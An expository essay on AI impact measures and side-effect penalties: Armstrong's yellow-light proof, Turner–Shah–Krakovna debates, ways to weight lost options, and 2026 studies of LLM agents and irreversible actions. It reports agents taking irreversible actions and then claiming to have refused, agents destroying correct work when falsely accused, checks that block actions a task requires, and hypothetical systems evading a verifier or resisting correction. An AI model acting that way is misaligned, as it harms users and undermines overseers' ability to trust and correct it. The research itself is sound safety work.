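The fourth premise of the bucket argument depends on how wide a range of preferences the robot has to respect. In *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), Armstrong takes the widest possible range. He imagines scientists who announce a low-impact AI system with only four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists cannot remember which.

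Nobody would call a system low-impact if one of its outputs started a nuclear war. But a utility function could assign an astronomically low score to any history in which a yellow light shines in a particular room during a particular hour, and 0 to all others. Under that function, turning on the light would be far worse than starting the war, which would count as harmless.

This generalises into a short proof. An action has low impact for a utility function U if it changes the value of U by no more than some small amount. If an action makes any difference at all, its outcome h differs from the baseline outcome. We can then define a U that equals −N for h and 0 for everything else, with N as large as we like, and the action has a huge impact for that U. An AI system that must be low-impact for every possible utility function can therefore only take actions that leave the world exactly as it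 would have been in the baseline.

Averaging over utility functions makes useful action possible again, but the resulting measure can't distinguish trivial changes from catastrophic ones. Suppose each utility function gives every outcome an independent random score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average difference between the scores of any two outcomes is then 1/3. Swapping a green light for a red one therefore has the same average impact as swapping it for a nuclear war.

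Armstrong concludes that a designer has to choose a set of utility functions that partly captures human values. He says this choice is often implicit in a model's assumptions, as in papers whose models protect vases but ignore the convection currents in the room. His other example is less artificial than the yellow light. Under a benevolent utility function with a steep enough discount for delay, it would be intolerable for an AI system to stay in its box, since people are suffering while it waits.

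The proof shows only that the set of all utility functions is too wide. Armstrong infers from failed attempts, many of them his own, that a narrower set must come from human values. He reports that other researchers seldom dispute the formal point, but think that finding the right formalism is most of the work and that someone can add the right set later. He expects choosing the set to be much harder than the rest.

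#### Turner's objection to the framing

Turner replied that the argument should measure how much an action changes the best score still attainable, not how much it changes the score of the outcome.

With random scores, the measure can distinguish switching on the light from a nuclear war without anyone specifying that war is bad. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are attainable at the start. The robot can switch the light off again, so all 1,000 remain attainable and the average loss is 0. If only ten remain attainable after a nuclear war, the formula for the average best score gives a loss of 1000/1001 − 10/11, or about 0.09.

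This answers the version of the argument that averages over utility functions, but not the version that covers all of them, because a goal can concern the whole course of history. Once a yellow light has shone, the goal that no yellow light ever shines there is lost for good, and its attainable score falls by N. A measure like Turner's permits this because it limits each goal's scores to the same range. If the goal about yellow lights is one of a thousand, it contributes at most a thousandth of the average. The proof therefore doesn't apply, but the designer has decided that no goal may count for more than any other, even one that people would put far above the rest.

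#### Setting odd goals aside informally

Shah also thought that Armstrong's argument proved too little, even though he doubted neutral measures himself. He compared it to a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method succeeds on every possible problem. Programming language researchers regularly face such theorems and still get decent results in most cases. Likewise, an AI system that describes the world in natural categories probably wouldn't treat an extreme aversion to yellow lights as a reasonable goal.

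Armstrong answered that this was his point, since someone has to define "reasonable", at least to some extent. Shah replied that they don't have to define it formally. Informal reasoning can justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion. Shah was mainly defending work on corrigibility, the aim of building AI systems that accept correction, and said he had a similar problem with impact measures.

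Shah's answer is a good reason not to abandon a research programme over the yellow-light example. It helps guaranteed-safe AI less, because the verifier needs a formal specification. People can agree informally that an aversion to yellow lights is silly, but the specification needs an explicit rule to exclude it, and whoever writes that rule has to choose which goals are silly.

### Shah's three requirements

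Shah argues that it is hard for a measure to be objective, safe and useful all at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI system do what people want from it. Shah expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties. Turner's discussion thread *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* reproduces the March 2019 passage in which he makes this argument.

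In an earlier exchange with Turner, he made the stronger claim that no measure can have all three. He added that he had not proved this or given an argument strong enough that everyone should mostly believe it. But he found the argument convincing enough to want anyone proposing a measure to explain why it fails for theirs.

Any two of the three properties, objectivity, safety and usefulness, are easy to combine. A penalty of zero for everything is objective and useful. A measure that encoded human values correctly would be safe and useful. Shah gave an example that is objective and safe. Suppose the best possible task reward is 1, doing nothing earns 0, and doing anything else incurs a penalty of 2. The robot can then earn at most 1 − 2 = −1 by acting, so it does nothing.

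Shah was responding to Turner's list of desired properties for an impact measure, which included ignoring human values, working in any environment and penalizing irreversible changes more heavily. Shah thought the constant penalty satisfied the whole list except for the requirement that the measure rest on a natural and clearly defined concept. He even considered a constant penalty of 1.01 more natural than a penalty on gains in attainable utility. The example shows that a list of safety properties has to include usefulness explicitly, since otherwise a measure that permits nothing can pass, but it doesn't show that neutrality, safety and usefulness conflict.

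Shah used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human players at the board game Go. Most people consider it an achievement, but if people had valued human superiority at games very highly, it would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values would have to treat building AlphaGo the same way in both worlds, so it would either fail to prevent the catastrophe in that world or prevent something useful in ours.

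This argument becomes a proof if "safe" means safe under every possible set of values. Every useful action is a catastrophe under some possible set of values, so a measure that is safe in this sense must forbid every useful action. The reasoning is the same as in the yellow-light proof, but applied to prohibitions.

A designer needs only a measure that is safe for the values people actually have, and the proof doesn't rule that out. A rule that doesn't mention values could still happen to forbid every plan that is catastrophic for people and permit most others, just as a speed limit can protect pedestrians without mentioning them. Whether a designer could find such a rule, and know it was the right one, depends on what human catastrophes have in common. Shah's claim about actual values is therefore a conjecture, though the AlphaGo case makes it plausible.

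### Turner's reply about power

Turner thinks human catastrophes do have something in common, in that they destroy people's ability to get what they want. A low-impact AI system could beat people at Go and still leave them able to beat it afterwards, for instance by switching it off. AlphaGo would be a catastrophe only if people had a goal that a single defeat ruined forever, and Turner doesn't believe human goals are like that. If they were, learning that a particular event had happened in the distant past would partly ruin the universe for people.

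His later essays give two reasons to think people's prospects are more robust than this. Much of what people care about adds up across places and times, so a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from making things better elsewhere. And people who still have resources, time and competence can usually use them to create more of what they value.

This is the most substantial reply to Shah, because it proposes a specific feature that a neutral measure could track. It also changes "safe" to mean that people can recover from whatever the robot does, so the husband's bath water would hardly count. Wei Dai, another participant in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, concluded that an AI system that is safe only in this sense isn't suitable for ordinary tasks such as inventing a better widget. In his view, it would make sense to use it only for reducing risks to humanity's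 survival, where lesser side effects might be worth accepting.

Dai also gave the example of a person whose goal is never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations. A single instance would defeat that goal. Turner conceded that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an AI system's own computations, but he regarded that as a separate problem. For other suffering, he doubted that people have an all-or-nothing goal. He thought they want as little of it as possible, so preventing more would still matter after one instance. That seems right about most people's aims, but an outcome can be terrible without being irrecoverable, and a measure of lost power doesn't penalize an outcome merely for being terrible.

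Another objection concerns gradual catastrophes. Another participant in the exchange expected AI to make the world change faster and faster, until people had to rely on AI systems to achieve anything and could no longer choose the direction of change. People would have wanted each step at the time. It is hard to say in what sense this path has a higher impact than one where AI successfully helps people through the same changes. Turner answered that limiting each system's impact would at least slow the process. He acknowledged that the combined impact of low-impact systems might exceed the sum of their individual limits unless someone designed the measure to prevent it.

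#### Whether predicting approval counts as knowing values

Turner's measure also takes account of what people want in a less obvious way. The system loses attainable utility if people switch it off, so it avoids actions that would make them much more likely to do so. If a plan would horrify people, the world model predicts the shutdown and the penalty rises, without anyone having to supply a list of horrifying plans.

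Shah liked this feature but thought it supported his own argument, because the measure becomes less independent of people's values as the system's safety depends more on predicting what they will approve of. Turner replied that the measure still doesn't need learned values as an input. Their disagreement is partly about what "neutral" means. In the sense used here, the measure is still neutral because it doesn't weight losses by how much people care about them. But it relies on a model of human reactions, and it doesn't protect against harms that people don't notice or can't respond to in time.

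Shah also pointed out that the measure can prevent a system from stopping an asteroid because the effect would be large, even if the system knows that people would want it to do so. He suggested, with little confidence, that a more ordinary task raises a similar problem. Either the method cannot design a robot to care for elderly people while keeping measured impact low, or the setting that permits this would also permit some catastrophic plan for another goal.

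Turner thought that Shah's general claim was hard to test, and asked critics to describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact. One participant suggested a hidden copy of the AI system whose only purpose was to take over unused resources while cancelling every effect that the measure could detect. Turner answered that releasing the copy would itself change what others could achieve, so the measure would penalize it. The participant replied that the copy could replenish whatever it took and help anyone it had impeded. They did not settle the matter. Turner also argued that several problems with impact measures had once looked impossible but turned out to be solvable, so researchers should be wary of concluding that a problem is impossible because they can't see how to solve it.

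### The butterfly and the hurricane

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described two cases to Krakovna that test several of these arguments. In the first, a butterfly flaps its wings, and a year later all the weather on Earth is different. That probably shouldn't count as a side effect. In the second, someone deliberately intervenes in the climate so that a hurricane hits an important city, which should count as one. Filan asked how the cases differ, apart from people caring about one and not the other.

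A butterfly's influence on the weather differs from that of someone who can steer a hurricane, and the difference doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. *Causation Beyond Manipulation* argues that, in a chaotic system, a butterfly can affect whether a storm occurs without affecting its probability. Before the butterfly moves, small uncertainties about the atmosphere already allow for every kind of weather a year ahead. The flap affects which of these possibilities comes about but doesn't change the forecast. If the chance of a hurricane hitting the city in a given week is 1%, it is 1% with or without the flap, while someone who can steer the hurricane might raise it to 90%.

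A measure that compares forecasts can therefore exclude the butterfly and count the attack without using information about values. The rule against knowably affecting large amounts of energy gives the same result, since it would let a robot twitch its elbow freely unless the robot had worked out which twitch would cause a hurricane.

The cases become harder when both options involve steering. In one of Filan's test cases, developed from the wiki page *low impact*, an AI system has to cool a data centre. Normal cooling disturbs the atmosphere, which causes some hurricanes over uninhabited land and prevents others. The system could instead send hurricanes to industrial countries to destroy their ability to emit greenhouse gases, which would make the data centre easier to cool. Both plans result in about the same total number of hurricanes, so a measure based on global averages cannot distinguish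 between them.

Steering a hurricane away from people is also possible in principle. In simulations with a deep-learning weather model, small, precisely timed disturbances shifted a hurricane's track days later, so that it missed a major city. The table applies three neutral measures to the butterfly and to different ways of steering a storm, comparing each with leaving the weather alone.

| Event | Difference in the actual outcome | Difference in the forecast | Loss of attainable goals |
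|---|---|---|---|
| A butterfly flaps its wings | large | none | none expected |
| A hurricane is steered from empty land to a city | large | large | large |
| A hurricane is steered from a city to empty land | large | large | none, with a large gain |
| A hurricane is steered from a warehouse district to an old cemetery | large | large | probably none, with some gain |

A measure based only on forecasts can't distinguish the attack from the rescue, since each changes the city's chance of being hit by the same amount. A measure that counts attainable goals can, because a ruined city makes most goals harder to achieve for years. This supports Turner's view that a neutral measure can detect a large disaster. But if the measure also penalises gains, as attainable utility preservation does, it discourages the rescue about as strongly as the attack. It would probably also favour the warehouses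 over the cemetery, whatever the families of the dead thought. The hurricane cases therefore don't show that every neutral measure fails at the scale of cities, but the failure still occurs, as with the heirloom, when people value a thing for reasons other than its use.

#### Chaos is a problem for weighted measures too

Forecasts solve the butterfly problem only if the penalty is calculated from them. A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* considered a measure that compares a coarse description of the actual world with the world as it would have been without the AI system. The system's existence changes the weather, so the commenter expected it to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the weather back onto its original course and lower its penalty. Giving more weight to important features wouldn't help, because storms affect those too. Another participant replied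 that the penalty should compare the system's own beliefs about what will happen after each action. If two ways of moving some electrons lead to the same predictions, the difference between them adds no penalty, so the system has no reason to cancel its effects.

That reply works as long as the penalty uses everything the system knows. Krakovna warned in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* that if a measure exempts butterfly effects, a system may have an incentive to cause them deliberately. People hold nobody responsible for effects that are hard to predict, but a more capable system might predict them and use them to achieve its ends. The danger is greatest if the system plans with a better model than the one used to calculate the penalty. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier works with a separate world model, so a system that understood the weather better than that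 model could steer a hurricane and still be certified as causing no change. The simplest remedy Krakovna could see was to restrict how well the system can model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful. More information about human values would not make the penalty's model as accurate as the system's.

#### Why Krakovna gave up on neutrality

Krakovna's strongest reason for doubting neutral measures was that they count irrelevant details, as in the dust example. In the same 2019 thread, she predicted that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. A system with limited senses would avoid some of this because it couldn't tell those arrangements apart, but it might also fail to detect poisonous gas in a room, which people care about very much. It seemed difficult to her to filter out irrelevant factors automatically, and she thought this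 might mean that no measure could be both useful and truly neutral.

Turner objected that the real-world version of his method scores sequences of the system's observations, not states of the world, so different arrangements of air molecules wouldn't by themselves affect the system's behaviour. This resolves the problem with the molecules, but the poisonous gas remains a problem if the system's sensors cannot detect it. Someone has to choose the sensors, and choosing them sensibly requires knowing what can hurt people.

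In the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a neutral measure probably couldn't be useful. She credited the point to Shah and cited Armstrong's bucket as an example, though she wasn't sure how much she liked the example. Her claim was a judgement about how hard the filtering problem is, and neither she nor Shah had a proof that it cannot be solved.

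## Where the weights could come from

A designer who gives up on neutrality needs a weight for each lost option. How hard these weights are to find depends partly on whether they apply to goals or to states. For example, weights on goals can easily express indifference to losing an egg, which is hard to express with weights on states.

### Weighting goals instead of states

Suppose an owner would mind losing a vase nine times as much as losing an egg, and nobody can mend either. The designer wants breaking the egg to count as a loss of 0.1 and breaking the vase as a loss of 0.9.

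One way to do this is to give each state its own weight, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested for relative reachability. Breaking the egg makes the two states with an intact egg unreachable, so their weights must add up to 0.1. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so their weights must add up to 0.9. If all four weights add up to 1, the weight a of the state with nothing broken determines the other three.

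| Egg | Vase | Weight | If a = 0 | If a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intact | whole | a | 0 | 0.1 |
| intact | broken | 0.1 − a | 0.1 | 0 |
| broken | whole | 0.9 − a | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| broken | broken | a | 0 | 0.1 |

Weights cannot be negative, so a is at most 0.1, and the state with a broken egg and a whole vase has a weight of at least 0.8. The designer meant only that the egg hardly matters. But if a state's weight is the chance that someone will later want to reach it, as in the future-tasks method, these weights imply that the owner will probably want a broken egg.

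The two losses also don't sum to the loss from breaking both items, except in an absurd case. Breaking both makes three states unreachable, with a total weight of 1 − a. This equals 0.1 + 0.9 only if a is 0, and then the state with nothing broken has no weight.

Weights on goals avoid both problems. Any state with a whole vase meets the goal "the vase is whole", whatever has happened to the egg. With a weight of 0.9 on that goal and 0.1 on "the egg is intact", the total penalty for losing both is 1 in either order. A room with twenty items needs twenty weights instead of a million. Recording nine positions for the egg makes no difference, because the egg meets the same goal in all of them.

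The designer does have to notice when one thing can replace another. If either of two spare keys opens the door, the goal to protect is "at least one key works". Giving each key its own weight would penalise the loss of one even though the owner can still get in.

### Learning weights from human feedback

Krakovna and colleagues proposed learning the weights from human feedback. Usually, people say which of two outcomes they prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until they predict the answers. In a common model, someone chooses to lose the egg rather than the vase with probability 1/(1 + e^−(v − g)), where v is the weight on the vase and g the weight on the egg. If the owner gives up the egg in 90% of comparisons, v − g is ln 9, or about 2.2.

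That number measures how consistently the owner chooses, which is only a rough guide to how much they care. An owner who always gives up an egg before a mug, and a mug before the heirloom, shows the order of the three weights but puts no upper limit on the gaps between them. We can learn more by asking about trade-offs. If the owner would wait ten minutes to save the mug, but not an hour, the mug's weight is between the value of ten minutes and that of an hour.

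Krakovna and colleagues were unsure how well a robot could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects in general. They expected this to depend on how varied the feedback settings were and how well the robot generalised from them, both of which are hard to quantify. They thought a built-in penalty for side effects would be more reliable, and that combining it with oversight could reduce the amount of feedback people have to give.

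Feedback can also come too late. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it, not knowing that this carries a penalty. The user's complaint can teach the agent to go around the rug next time, and someone can clean the rug. But if an owner first mentions the heirloom after the robot has broken it, the information is of little further use.

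### Inferring weights from how people left the world

If a vase has stood unbroken in a busy hallway for months, that is evidence that somebody has been careful with it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this kind of inference into an algorithm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the same idea with a carpet on a route to the robot's goal. If nobody has walked on the carpet, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

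The designer supplies a model of how the world changes and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting in this world for a certain number of steps, and that she usually takes good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. For each possible set of feature weights θ, it calculates how probable it is that Alice would have left the world in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

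p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over all possible pasts of p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

It then looks for the weights that best explain s₀, given a prior over the weights, and combines them with the robot's task reward.

As a simplified example, suppose a careless person has a 5% chance of breaking the vase each day they walk past it, a careful person has a 0.1% chance, and Alice is equally likely to be either. After 50 days, the probability that the vase is still whole is 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08 if she is careless and 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95 if she is careful. If the vase is whole, she is therefore about 93% likely to be careful. After only five days, the figure is 56%. If the vase is in an attic she never enters, it would be whole either way, so the figure stays at 50%.

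Shah and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability in several small grid worlds.

| Test | Inferred weights | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest route | avoids it | avoids it |
| Moving toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction to do so | harvests them | does nothing |
| Train that needs a battery, with no instruction to supply one | supplies it | lets the train stop |
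| Vase far from Alice's route but on the robot's | breaks it | avoids it |

The battery test is the closest to the problem of the egg and the heirloom. Using a battery is irreversible because nobody replaces it, so relative reachability penalises using one. The inference method inferred that batteries were there to be used, because one of the two was gone and the train was running. In a kitchen, a half-empty egg box beside an unbroken vase would similarly suggest that eggs are there to be used and the vase is to be kept intact.

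The method fails in the far-away vase example. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from its survival and gave broken vases a weight close to zero. When the robot instead treated every starting position for Alice as equally likely, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so it avoided the vase. But an owner who locks an heirloom in a cabinet prevents anyone from breaking it by accident, so the robot may learn least about the things people protect best. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there despite what people do, so a robot using this method wouldn't infer the preference.

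The assumed length of Alice's stay matters too. The robot learned little if it assumed too short a stay. If it assumed too long a stay, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring tasks.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the method to make robots interfere with changes they hadn't caused, because it treats the starting state as already well arranged. The toy train example is some evidence against this, since the robot put no weight on the train's position and let it move. But the robot could do so only because it had a correct model of how the train moves. It also had a feature for broken vases, so the designer had already supplied the information that vases might matter.

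### Asking about particular features

A robot could ask its owner what they care about instead of inferring it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of the world into free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the owner says otherwise.

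Asking the owner about everything would be too annoying, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, the robot has to reach a switch, and its possible routes involve dirtying a carpet, moving one of two boxes or opening a door. It doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door, because no best plan would change them, whatever the owner said.

The robot then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the most it could lose by not having asked something else. If crossing the carpet would save four minutes and moving a box would save three, and the robot may ask about only one, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the owner says no to the carpet but would have agreed to the box, and the robot loses three minutes, whereas it could lose four by asking about the box.

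In 1,500 trials on random grids with ten carpets, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search for the best question and took much less time. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh looked for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

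This method needs very little information about values, because the owner only answers yes or no for each feature. In effect, each feature has a weight of zero or infinity. These weights let a robot break eggs for an omelette and walk around a vase, but they can't distinguish a faint preference from a strong one. The owner could give slightly more detailed answers if allowed to say, for instance, that a door may be open for a while as long as the robot closes it again.

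The owner also has to understand what they are agreeing to. Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door can let the cat out, but an owner who says the door may stay open might be thinking only about the draught.

### Weighting by other people's goals

A robot that leaves with the only key to a workshop takes away other people's options, not its own. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore reward a robot for the state in which it leaves things for others. When it finishes, it receives an extra

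α × Σ over value functions V of P(V) × V(s)

Here V(s) is how well someone with particular goals and abilities can expect to do from the final state s, P(V) is the probability of that value function, and α is a "caring coefficient". A version meant to discourage harm without encouraging help replaces V(s) with the value at the starting state whenever V(s) is higher, so improvements add no reward.

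In one experiment, two agents act at the same time and share a key, and the size of α determines how much the first agent will give up.

| α | First agent's behaviour | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

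The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so even a very small α is enough to make the first agent return it. Higher values can make a robot too considerate. In another example, a neighbour loses 20 points whenever someone crosses their garden. With a coefficient of 1 for that neighbour, the robot walks around the garden, but with a coefficient of 10 it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces a third person to take the longer route too.

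The designer has to provide the probabilities and the coefficients. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that the probabilities could come from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but they do not develop a method for obtaining them. The coefficients also have to make different people's scores comparable, and there is no agreed scale on which one person's garden counts for 20 and another's delay for 1.

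Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tried to avoid giving the robot other people's goals by having it imagine itself in their position. In their grid worlds, a person is trapped in a vat, and the only way to free them is to smash it. The robot has learned from experience that it gets stuck if it enters a vat. In one test, the robot rescued the person in 0.3% of runs when it had only a penalty for side effects. Adding a reward for improving the person's situation raised this to 99.8%.

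Here, the loss of an object clearly matters much less than what the loss makes possible. But imagining oneself in someone else's place works only for needs that the two share. A robot in the owner's position would be just as stuck in a vat, but it wouldn't miss a grandmother's vase.

### A prior over later requests

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a penalty from the idea behind the future-tasks method, that lost options matter because someone may want them later. In the paper's model, the robot does not know the owner's true reward function R. It has only a prior, which gives the probability of each possible R. At each step, the owner reveals R with probability p, and from then on the robot pursues it as well as it can.

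Turner and colleagues prove that, before the owner reveals R, the robot does best by maximising

(1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V_R(s)]

where E is the average over the prior, and V_R(s) is the highest discounted score the robot could achieve on R from state s. It discounts each further step by (1 − p)γ, which allows for the chance that the owner has spoken by then. The robot therefore balances what the owner probably wants now against staying able to do what they may ask for later.

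The same solution can also be written as a penalty. The robot maximises the expected reward minus p/(1 − p) times the expected drop in V_R compared with a baseline. This multiplier serves as the penalty weight β. It is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5.

#### Chance times stakes

The expected drop shows what the weight on each option should be. Suppose the owner will want goal i with probability qᵢ, and achieving it would be worth uᵢ. Let Cᵢ be the robot's chance of achieving it, discounted for delay, so that V for this goal is uᵢ × Cᵢ. If an action lowers Cᵢ by dᵢ, the expected loss is

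Σ over goals i of qᵢ × uᵢ × dᵢ

This is the weighted sum from earlier, with weights wᵢ = qᵢ × uᵢ, where qᵢ is the chance that someone will want option i and uᵢ is what is at stake if they do.

The table applies this to three household items. The numbers are invented, and the stakes are in the same units as the task reward. The egg's drop of 18% comes from the earlier example of a trip to the shop. The chance for the fire extinguisher is that of a fire starting before anyone notices the extinguisher is missing, since it is too late to buy another once the fire has started.

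| Option | Chance wanted (q) | Stake (u) | Weight (q × u) | Drop (d) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An egg for cooking | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| The heirloom, whole | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| A working fire extinguisher | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The owner will almost certainly never need the extinguisher, but losing it is still over a hundred times as bad as losing the egg. Weights based only on how often people use things would rank the extinguisher last, while weights based only on stakes would rank it above the heirloom. Equal weights, as in the future-tasks method, amount to assuming that the chance of needing something, multiplied by the stakes, is the same for everything.

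The world model supplies d, so the designer needs outside information only for the product of q and u. This is convenient because, as Kreps showed, a person's choices between menus cannot separate the two. The designer does need to separate them if one of them changes. For example, if the owner goes on holiday for a month, the chance that they will want an egg falls, but the value of an egg to someone who wants one stays the same.

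Measuring stakes in units of task reward also removes the need to tune β. If delay hardly matters, the penalties for a permanent loss add up to its expected loss over the steps until the owner speaks. A five-egg omelette then brings a penalty of about 0.45 for the eggs and a reward of 10, while the shortcut through the vase brings a penalty of 45 and a reward of 0.2. The robot therefore cooks the omelette and walks around the vase. When every state had equal weight, no value of β could produce both behaviors in the same kitchen.

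#### How much depends on the prior

Turner and colleagues tested the approach in two small worlds from the earlier experiments, one with a crate and one with a pacing human. The robot learned its true goal at step 10. They compared robots trained only on the task with robots trained using attainable utility preservation and random auxiliary goals.

For 1,000 random true goals, the cautious robot scored higher in 78% with the crate but in only 49% with the human. When the true goal was the designers' own, which included avoiding the side effect, it scored 472 points more with the crate and 495 more with the human. When the true goal was the exact opposite, it scored only 2 points less with the crate and 20 less with the human.

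Turner and colleagues are not sure why the results for random goals differ. In the world with the human, caution was worth almost nothing on average under one prior and a great deal under another, so the right size for a penalty depends heavily on the prior. They hope existing methods produce behaviour that doesn't depend much on the prior, and they acknowledge that a realistic prior is hard to specify.

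Another limit is that the penalty almost disappears if p is close to 0, so a robot that wrongly expects no further requests has little reason to keep options open. The formula also protects the robot's own ability to pursue goals, and Turner and colleagues warn that such a robot might prevent people from correcting it.

Heitzig and Potham rely on a similar prior when they suggest using learned probabilities for goals in their measure of human power. By adjusting how fast the robot learns and forgets, a designer could set it anywhere between ignoring people's actual goals and acting as an ordinary assistant.

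If the goal of a whole vase had probability 0.9 and the goal of an intact egg had probability 0.1, and both were certain to be attainable, losing the egg would count as a loss of log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits and losing the vase as log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.3 bits, instead of 1 bit each. However, this prior reflects only how likely each goal is. Losing a goal with probability 0.001, such as putting out a fire, would count as about 0.0014 bits, however much was at stake.

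### Language models as judges

Language models have learned from large amounts of text how people treat eggs, heirlooms and fire extinguishers, so a designer could ask one to estimate the chance and the stake for each option without studying a particular owner. But an agent can use these estimates only if it notices that it is about to lose an option, and recent studies mostly test this narrower ability.

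In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 small worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can rule out the change it needs to make. DeepSeek Flash rarely made this mistake. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-4o-mini made it in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

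The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading had no such effect. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. Notes that named exactly what each record would rule out worked no better. These models could evidently work out what they would lose, but did so reliably only when reminded as they chose. A measure that requires an estimate of lost options before each action would provide that reminder. Nothing Zhang tried helped GPT-4o-mini.

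Some agents take irreversibility into account. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), four of 13 agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act when the action was reversible. Others raise the problem too late. In another test, among the runs where Qwen3.5-27B went ahead with an irreversible cancellation, it told the user afterwards in 63% that there had been another match. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. It also finds that knowing when not to act is largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so a more capable agent may not be a better judge.

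#### Adding a separate check

An outside check can make up for some of these failures. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy blocked deletions and other destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a mistake or the user confirmed again. In tests with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this lowered the rate of harmful over-correction from 42% to 12%. A written rule requiring the agent to find such evidence before acting lowered the rate to 13% without blocking any actions.

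Such checks can also interfere with the task. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, compared two of them on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. One was a language-model critic that judged whether an action matched the user's intentions. The other, POLAR, used a handwritten list of how to undo each action. For actions that the agent can only partly undo, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, a person assigns the remaining loss a number between 0 and 1. POLAR scores a recovery plan by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. If the person sets the loss from the fee at 0.3, the score is at most 0.7 and POLAR blocks the booking.

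POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, and the critic improved it in nine. On the airline tasks, POLAR beat the critic for all six models. However, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the strongest agents tested, did worse with either check than with neither at all three companies. These scores don't measure how much harm the checks prevented, only success at the task, but they suggest that a check based on reversibility alone can block actions that the task requires.

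#### What developers' labels leave out

Published rules for tools provide only part of the information a judge would need. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI systems to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these labels don't directly cover how to undo an action, who may undo it, what that would cost or how long it remains possible. The specification also includes a warning against relying on labels from sources the user doesn't trust. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their five classes, 118 of 481 tools fell into a different class than in their own draft.

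That draft is uncertain because AI helped write it. Sufi then rated a sample of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. In one case, the AI system wrongly suggested the safest class for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option to save results to a file.

Other differences depended on whether an outsider might already have seen the change, and on who could reverse it. Someone can delete a public message, but its readers may remember it. Restoring an old copy of a file can erase work a colleague has added since.

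A definition of irreversibility can also include cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. A language model that applies this definition has to judge how much expense is too much for the people affected, even before it considers how much they would miss what they lost.

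## Whether weighting brings back the problem of specifying values

Estimates of what people will want, and how badly, are information about human values. A limit on irreversible change was attractive because it seemed to need no such information. A critic can therefore argue that weighting leads back to the original problem:

1. A useful measure of lost options needs weights.
2. The weights must track how much people care about each loss.
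3. Anyone who can supply those weights could specify the right goal directly.
4. So a designer gains nothing by writing a reversibility rule instead of a goal.

The first premise of this regress argument is true of a household robot, since a neutral measure does not distinguish an heirloom from an egg, or a widow's bucket of water from an ordinary one. It is less clearly true of a rule meant only to prevent disasters on the scale of a ruined city, because a count of attainable goals might detect those without weights.

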